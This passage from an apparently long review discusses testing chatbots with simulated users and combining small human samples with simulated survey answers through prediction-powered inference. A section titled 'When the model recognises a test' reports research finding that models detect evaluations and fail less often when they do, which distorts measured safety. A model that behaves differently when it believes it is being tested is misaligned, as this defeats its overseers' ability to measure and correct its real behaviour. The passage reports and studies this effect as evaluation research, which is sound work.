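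Simulating the testers doesn't spare everyone from distressing material. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians still had to read the conversations, so they had mental health support available.

### What a hint demands of a chatbot

When a user hints at being in danger instead of saying so plainly, the chatbot has to notice the hint, recognize that it may signal danger and ask about it before it can find a good response. Bentley and colleagues' scoring guide separately assesses whether a chatbot detects a risk, confirms it and guides the user to human help. It also penalizes unnecessary safety questions, so a chatbot cannot do well by treating every sad remark as an emergency.

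Mock and colleagues had a language model examine the saved reasoning that nine chatbots wrote before replying. In this reasoning, the chatbots treated a warning sign as a safety concern in 89% of cases after the teenager had fully disclosed it, 79% after a partial disclosure, and 69% when the sign appeared in the opening message. In another 30% of those opening-message cases, they mentioned the sign without connecting it to a risk, so they rarely overlooked these early signs altogether.

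When the reasoning missed the risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not plan every necessary step, 58% still failed, compared with 14% when it planned every step. Saved reasoning can be incomplete and the cases may have differed in difficulty, but the gap between 58% and 14% is large. Chatbots also failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, and telling them that the user was a teenager did not change this rate.

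One result seems to point the other way. When Mock and colleagues compared versions of the same scenario, failure rates depended less on how much the simulated teenager disclosed than on whether they refused help or objected to a limit. The design may explain this, because the simulated teenager brought up the missing fact later even if the chatbot never asked about it. A real teenager whose hint went unanswered might close the app, in which case the simulation understates the consequences of missing the hint.

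*SAFE-Teen* varied whether the teenager spoke directly, gave only some details, deflected or denied the problem, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing hesitation. None of them compares the fillers, self-repairs or hedges of human and simulated testers, so they don't show whether simulated users hesitate where people in trouble would.

The difference could matter a great deal in a short message. "I'm fine" is a denial, while "I'm fine, I guess" gives the reader a reason to ask more. Margy's late, flat "okay" similarly led Emma to ask whether the work had to be done now. If a simulated teenager always writes "I'm fine", a chatbot can pass the test without having to ask a follow-up question. Researchers could test this by taking messages from people who have agreed to share them, removing the hedges from one copy, and comparing how often chatbots follow up on each version.

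### Who decides what is harmful?

Testers also have to recognise harmful answers, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, from raters chosen for their diversity. In the larger of its two parts, 173 people in the United States and India each judged whether replies were unsafe, with "unsure" as an option.

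A single verdict can hide disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the raters, and 70% of that group finds a reply unsafe, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 25% object (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20%), so a majority vote labels the reply safe, even though most of the group it may be about disagrees. But disagreement doesn't always reflect different values. *DICES Dataset* warns that some may come from rater error, poor task design or unclear conversations.

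*STAR* (2024) built these differences into a red-teaming exercise. Members of a demographic group made half of the attempts to get a model to produce harmful content about that group, and outsiders made the other half. The exercise also matched the people judging the results to the group concerned. This design lets researchers test whether group members find different faults than outsiders do, and whether they judge the same faults differently.

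There are good reasons to check whether a persona adds an insider's view before relying on it. In opinion surveys, models understate the variety of views within groups and often answer as outsiders imagine a group's members would. A red-team of such personas could therefore resemble the outsiders in *STAR* despite being labeled as insiders. *SimBench* (2025) includes the DICES ratings in a wider test of whether models can reproduce the answers of human groups.

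How a developer conveys the persona can matter too. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) studied how models respond to users with different backgrounds. On one set of questions, the difference between users aged 35–54 and those over 55 was 0.009 when the user stated their age, but −0.019 when earlier messages conveyed it. Both differences are tiny, but they have opposite signs, so a developer who tested only one version could draw the wrong conclusion about which age group the model favoured.

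### When the model recognises a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would with real users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. If a model recognises a share *r* of tests, the failure rate that the developer measures is

*r* × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *r*) × (failure rate when it does not).

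Suppose a model fails 10% of the time with real users but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 4.6%. The measured rate could also be too high, for example if a model treats a test as harmless fiction and complies.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are at OpenAI by asking GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. The model identified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of conventional test as tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

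The model seemed to recognise tests mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Simulated users are much politer and wordier than people, which may also reveal a test, but Williams and colleagues did not test their effect separately. Researchers could do this by having people and simulators make the same requests and asking the model which conversations were tests. They could then make the simulated messages shorter or more hesitant and see whether the model still recognised them as tests.

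More natural wording will not always help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that some tests involve high-stakes tasks that probably nobody has given a model yet, so the task itself is suspicious. But distressed teenagers do write to chatbots, so natural wording is more likely to help in *SAFE-Teen*.

Williams and colleagues used real conversations instead of simulated users. They took conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and had the new model write only the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real conversations. Among types of harmful content whose frequency changed substantially between models, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had collected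 because earlier models failed on them were right in only 7 of the 13, barely better than chance, though developers need such prompts to check whether known faults remain.

Real conversations preserve users' hedges and half-finished thoughts, but only up to the new model's reply. If the new model asks a better question than the old one, nobody knows how the user would have answered. The method can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, so developers still need human or simulated testers to look for it.

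## Combining a small human sample with simulated answers

A researcher who can afford only 200 interviews and does not trust simulated answers on their own can combine the two. She draws 10,000 profiles at random from the population and has a model answer for each. Then she interviews another 200 people, also chosen at random, and has the model answer for them too. She compares the 200 people's answers with the model's to see how far off the model is, and corrects the simulated average by that amount.

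Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for machine-learning predictions of all kinds, building on older techniques from survey sampling. Let *S* be the simulated average for the 10,000 profiles, *s* the simulated average for the 200 people, and *h* the average of those people's own answers. Then

estimate = *S* + (*h* − *s*).

The term in brackets is the average human answer minus the average simulated answer. Suppose the model predicts 70% support for a policy across the 10,000 profiles and 68% among the 200 interviewees, but only 55% of the interviewees say they support it. The difference is −13 points, so the corrected estimate is 57%.

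The model can be badly wrong without biasing this estimate. If both groups come from the same population, *S* and *s* have the same expected value, so they cancel out on average and the estimate has the same expected value as *h*. The simulation affects the estimate only through the gap between *S* and *s*, which here suggests that the interviewees happened to be slightly less supportive than the population.

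The cancellation works only if the people interviewed are a random sample of the population that the profiles represent, or if the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly. If opponents of the policy are more likely to hang up, the corrected estimate will be too high. Song, Kluger and colleagues point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that an estimate from the interviews alone would be biased too.

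The researcher must also simulate both groups in the same way. If the model gets long interview transcripts for the 200 people but only demographic facts for the 10,000 profiles, the error she measures on the 200 people won't apply to the 10,000 profiles. She can't use the 200 answers to train the model or choose the prompt, because the model's errors would then look smaller than they are. When Song and colleagues reused data on house prices in this way, their confidence intervals (the margins of error around an estimate) were too narrow.

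### How many people is a simulation worth?

The basic formula gives the simulation full weight, which can make the estimate less precise if the simulated answers say little about people's real ones. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight *w*:

estimate = *h* + *w*(*S* − *s*).

With *w* = 1 this is the basic formula, and with *w* = 0 it ignores the simulation. Let σ be the standard deviation of human answers, τ that of simulated answers, and *r* the correlation between a person's answer and its simulation. For *n* people and *N* other profiles, the variance of the estimate is

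σ²/*n* − 2*wr*στ/*n* + *w*²τ²(1/*n* + 1/*N*).

The first term is the variance of an estimate from people alone. The second is the gain from simulated answers that rise and fall with people's own, and the third is the noise that the simulation adds. The variance is lowest when *w* = *r*σ / (τ(1 + *n*/*N*)), and substituting this gives

(σ²/*n*) × (1 − *r*²*N*/(*N* + *n*)).

Dividing *n* by the second bracket gives the number of people who would provide the same precision without a simulation. For *n* = 200 and *N* = 10,000:

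- *r* = 0.2 gives 200 / 0.961 ≈ 208 people.
- *r* = 0.7 gives 200 / 0.520 ≈ 385 people.

Generating more answers hardly helps. Even an unlimited number of profiles would leave the first figure at 208 and raise the second only to 392. Hou and Wang point out that repeated answers for the same profile don't increase *N*.

The weight matters most when the correlation is low. If human and simulated answers vary equally and *r* is 0.2, the best weight is about 0.2. With full weight, the estimate from the 200 people and the simulation would be only as precise as one from about 123 people alone, so the researcher would do better to ignore the simulation.

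Correlations vary widely. Peng and colleagues' digital twins averaged about 0.20. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) analysed earlier data from twins of the same kind. They found a correlation of about 0.39 for the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone) and one of 0.86 for decisions about whether to buy groceries at a given price.

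The 0.86 correlation probably describes something other than single purchases, perhaps something like how many of the 40 products each person would buy. The twins matched 83.9% of individual buy-or-not answers, which would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.67, and a total over many answers is easier to predict than any one of them. The correlation in the formula has to be for the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

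| Correlation | What 200 people are worth | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 208 | Digital twins, average over many outcomes |
| 0.39 | 235 | Digital twins, conjunction fallacy |
| 0.78 | About 500 | A perfect twin, if 61% of the variation between people is stable |
| 0.86 | 728 | Digital twins, grocery purchases |

The third row uses Ahn and colleagues' estimate of how stable people's answers are. If that estimate applies to a survey's questions, then even with a perfect model, a sample of 200 people could be no more informative about a single question than a sample of about 500.

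Gains in practice have been small. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied the method to moral dilemmas. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the sample equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35. Hou and Wang report a gain of about 14% for an estimate of what people eat, but giving the simulation full weight made estimates less precise.

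The choice of prompt and model also matters. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of building a silicon sample and found that they differed substantially in how well they ranked participants. Researchers therefore need to measure the correlation for their own set-up rather than borrow a figure from another.

### Experiments with both kinds of participant

Broska and colleagues call an experiment that combines people and simulations a mixed-subjects design. The design treats the human answers as the truth and the simulated answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative. Researchers first run a pilot study to measure the correlation between human and simulated answers, then use it to calculate how to divide the budget between people and simulations.

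In an experiment, the researcher uses the human responses to measure and correct the error in the simulated average separately under each treatment. Lin, Yun and colleagues found that the model simulates a different sort of person under each treatment, and this correction also keeps the resulting errors from biasing the estimated effect.

The software guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives an example with a $5,000 budget, where each person costs $5 and each simulated answer costs one cent. The best design still includes 970 people, compared with 1,000 if the researcher buys no simulations. The other $150 pays for 7,500 profiles, each simulated under both treatments. This reduces the standard error from 0.0595 to 0.0431, and a study using only people would need about 1,900 of them to achieve the same result.

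That is an excellent return on $150, but the data are invented. Van Loon and Kanopka generated predictions that correlated with the answers at about 0.77 and 0.64. At a correlation of 0.2, the formula for an average implies that the same $5,000 would at best give the precision of about 1,025 people, a 2.5% gain that a researcher might reasonably decide isn't worth the trouble.

### When could simulated answers stand alone?

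Hullman and colleagues use two conditions from the economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan to explain when a researcher could do without the human sample. One is that the model's training data did not include the test questions or others of the kind being studied. Otherwise, the model's success on those questions may not carry over to new ones. Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so a researcher would need an open model or questions written after the model's training data ended.

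The other condition is that replacing people's answers with simulated ones doesn't change the quantity of interest. Even a highly accurate model can fail this condition. Suppose a model overstates Democrats' donations to charity by $2 and understates Republicans' by $2. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is right, but the gap between the parties is off by $4. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy. When researchers used the labels in a regression, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

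A researcher can verify this condition only with human answers to the question she is studying. Ludwig and colleagues propose using such answers to estimate how the model's error depends on the profile, then subtracting the predicted error from each simulated answer. This could correct the estimated gap between the parties as well as the average.

A single correction for everyone can make some groups' estimates worse. If a model overstates men's support by 20 points and gets women's right, the overall correction subtracts 10 points. The total is right, but women's support is 10 points too low. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which an overall correction increased the bias for women by 58.5%. Correcting each group separately avoids this, but each correction relies on fewer people.

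### Rules for trusting a simulated panel

In September 2026 Tigre and Souto proposed rules for when a company should trust a panel of simulated consumers, correct it or walk away. They start with the cheapest checks:

| Check | Proceed | Walk away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the simulated profiles cover the company's customers? | More than 10% of the sample is still effective after reweighting | Less than 1% |
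| Do different models rank customer groups in the same order? | All rank correlations above 0.80 | Any below 0.50 |
| Do people's answers rise with their simulated ones in every group? | Slope between 0.5 and 1.5 | Slope with the opposite sign |

A slope of 0.5 means that when two simulated answers differ by 10 points, the real ones differ by 5 on average. Tigre and Souto give inconsistent advice about slopes that have the right sign but fall outside the range. In their text they advise against using the simulated answers, but in their summary table they advise using caution or correcting the answers. The thresholds are working defaults, so a company should not treat 0.49 and 0.51 as very different results.

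The first two checks can rule a panel out, but they can't show it is right, because several models can make the same mistake. Trusting a panel always requires human answers, and that trust applies only to the type of question, model and population tested. In the grocery data, the slopes were between 0.80 and 0.93 for the full sample, but fell to between 0.21 and 0.28 when Tigre and Souto took high-income customers as the target.

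The correction method adjusts for people who don't respond, but it needs a complete record of everyone the company invited, whether each person answered, and what the company knew about them beforehand. That prior information must account for any link between people's answers and their decision to respond. A company that buys a ready-made panel of 200 people usually has no such record.

Tigre and Souto tested this method by hiding some of the human answers in existing surveys. When the chance that an answer was hidden depended only on recorded facts, the estimates were nearly unbiased. When it depended on the answer itself, estimated average ratings of American political parties were off by more than 5 points on a 100-point scale, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true average.

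They also found a mistake in their earlier method. Its adjustment for the model's errors cancelled out algebraically, so the result came mainly from the average of the human answers. The method had often looked successful because the human answers were good. Anyone testing a correction should therefore compare it with the human sample alone, as well as with the uncorrected simulation.

### Filling in missing answers

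Survey participants often skip questions, and researchers can use a model to fill in the missing answers. Statisticians call this imputation, and it may seem easier than simulating a whole respondent because the model can use the person's other answers.

However, the most accurate guesses can hide disagreement. Suppose 70% of people with a certain profile would answer yes. Filling every gap with "yes" is right 70% of the time but leaves out everyone who would say no. Drawing "yes" with a probability of 70% is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but it preserves the 70/30 split on average.

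Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested this with over five million filled-in answers from four American and German surveys. In the main test, they deleted half of the answers to a question, filled the gaps, and checked whether the relationship between the answers and political ideology was preserved. They first tried 84 ways of prompting two models. With the stronger model, rankings of these by accuracy correlated at most 0.32 with rankings by the quality of the final estimates. Accuracy was a better guide to that quality with the weaker model.

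Holtdirk and colleagues compared their best language-model set-up with multiple imputation, a standard method that fills each gap several times with different plausible values so that the margin of error reflects uncertainty about the missing answers. When the chance of an answer being missing depended on a recorded fact about the respondent, the 95% confidence intervals from multiple imputation contained the true value 95% of the time. Those from the best language model, which saw 100 similar respondents as examples, did so 88% of the time, and those from models that saw no examples did so 60–65% of the time. The best model took about 15 minutes per run on specialist hardware, while multiple imputation took seconds. The researchers recommend multiple imputation as the default, although they tested only open models of moderate size.

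### What correction cannot restore

Prediction-powered inference corrects an estimate of a quantity that the researcher also measured in people. As Hou and Wang point out, it does not change the simulated records. In the example above, the corrected estimate is 57%, but 70% of the 10,000 simulated respondents still support the policy. Anyone who later uses those records to study another question will be working with data that still contain the original errors.

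The correction also can't supply information missing from both samples. If the 200 people could only tick "support" or "oppose", the 57% may include many who have never thought about the policy and picked an answer at random. Simulated respondents can write plausible reasons for their answers, but the researcher can't tell how common those reasons are unless people gave reasons too.

Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample can reintroduce people's misunderstandings. People in Conrad and Schober's interviews often misunderstood terms that the interviewer could not explain. If simulated respondents applied the survey's definitions perfectly, the correction would count the gap between their answers and the human ones as model error and pull the average towards people's mistakes. The corrected average would reproduce what the survey would have found, with no sign that people had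 misunderstood the question.

Hou and Wang end their review with five designs for future research, which address problems such as new populations and how best to use human answers. None of the designs involves recording speech or response times.

### A proposal for recording doubt

The design proposed below would capture some of what is missing. None of the correction studies described above has tried it.

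1. Interview a random sample of 200 people by telephone and record them with their consent. Include easy questions, obscure issues and terms that people often misunderstand.
2. Simulate the same interviews for these people and for 10,000 other profiles. Use the same interviewer's script, let the model answer in its own words, and keep the recordings from it.
3. Have coders mark fillers, self-repairs and hedges in both sets of transcripts without knowing which are human.
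4. Ask people afterwards what they took the key terms to mean and why they answered as they did.
5. Repeat the questions a few weeks later to see which answers change.

The main test is whether simulated markers vary in frequency across questions as human ones do. Suppose 15% of people hesitate over an easy question and 45% over a hard one, while the simulator hesitates 30% of the time on both. Its overall rate matches the human average, but it would not help researchers identify the hard question. The survey would need many questions, because a correlation of 0.5 across only 20 questions has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. To keep the interviews short, researchers could give each person a different selection of questions.

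Once the recordings exist, the researcher can also correct the simulated rate of hesitation. For example, a hesitation marker might appear in 4% of the 10,000 simulated answers to a question, 35% of the 200 people's answers, and 5% of the answers simulated for those 200 people. The corrected rate with full weight is then 4 + (35 − 5) = 34%. By the information argument, simulated and human markers on the same question can be related only through the profile, so their correlation is probably low. Nearly all the information in the 34% would therefore come from the 200 people, and the researcher still would not know which of the other 10,000 would have hesitated.

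A web survey could record response times instead of speech. The model's computing time would not be comparable to a person's response time, but researchers could have the model predict how long each person would take and check the predictions against the 200 real times.

Speaking to an interviewer may change people's answers. Researchers who want to correct a typed survey should therefore randomly assign some of the human sample to the typed version and use only those people's answers for the correction.
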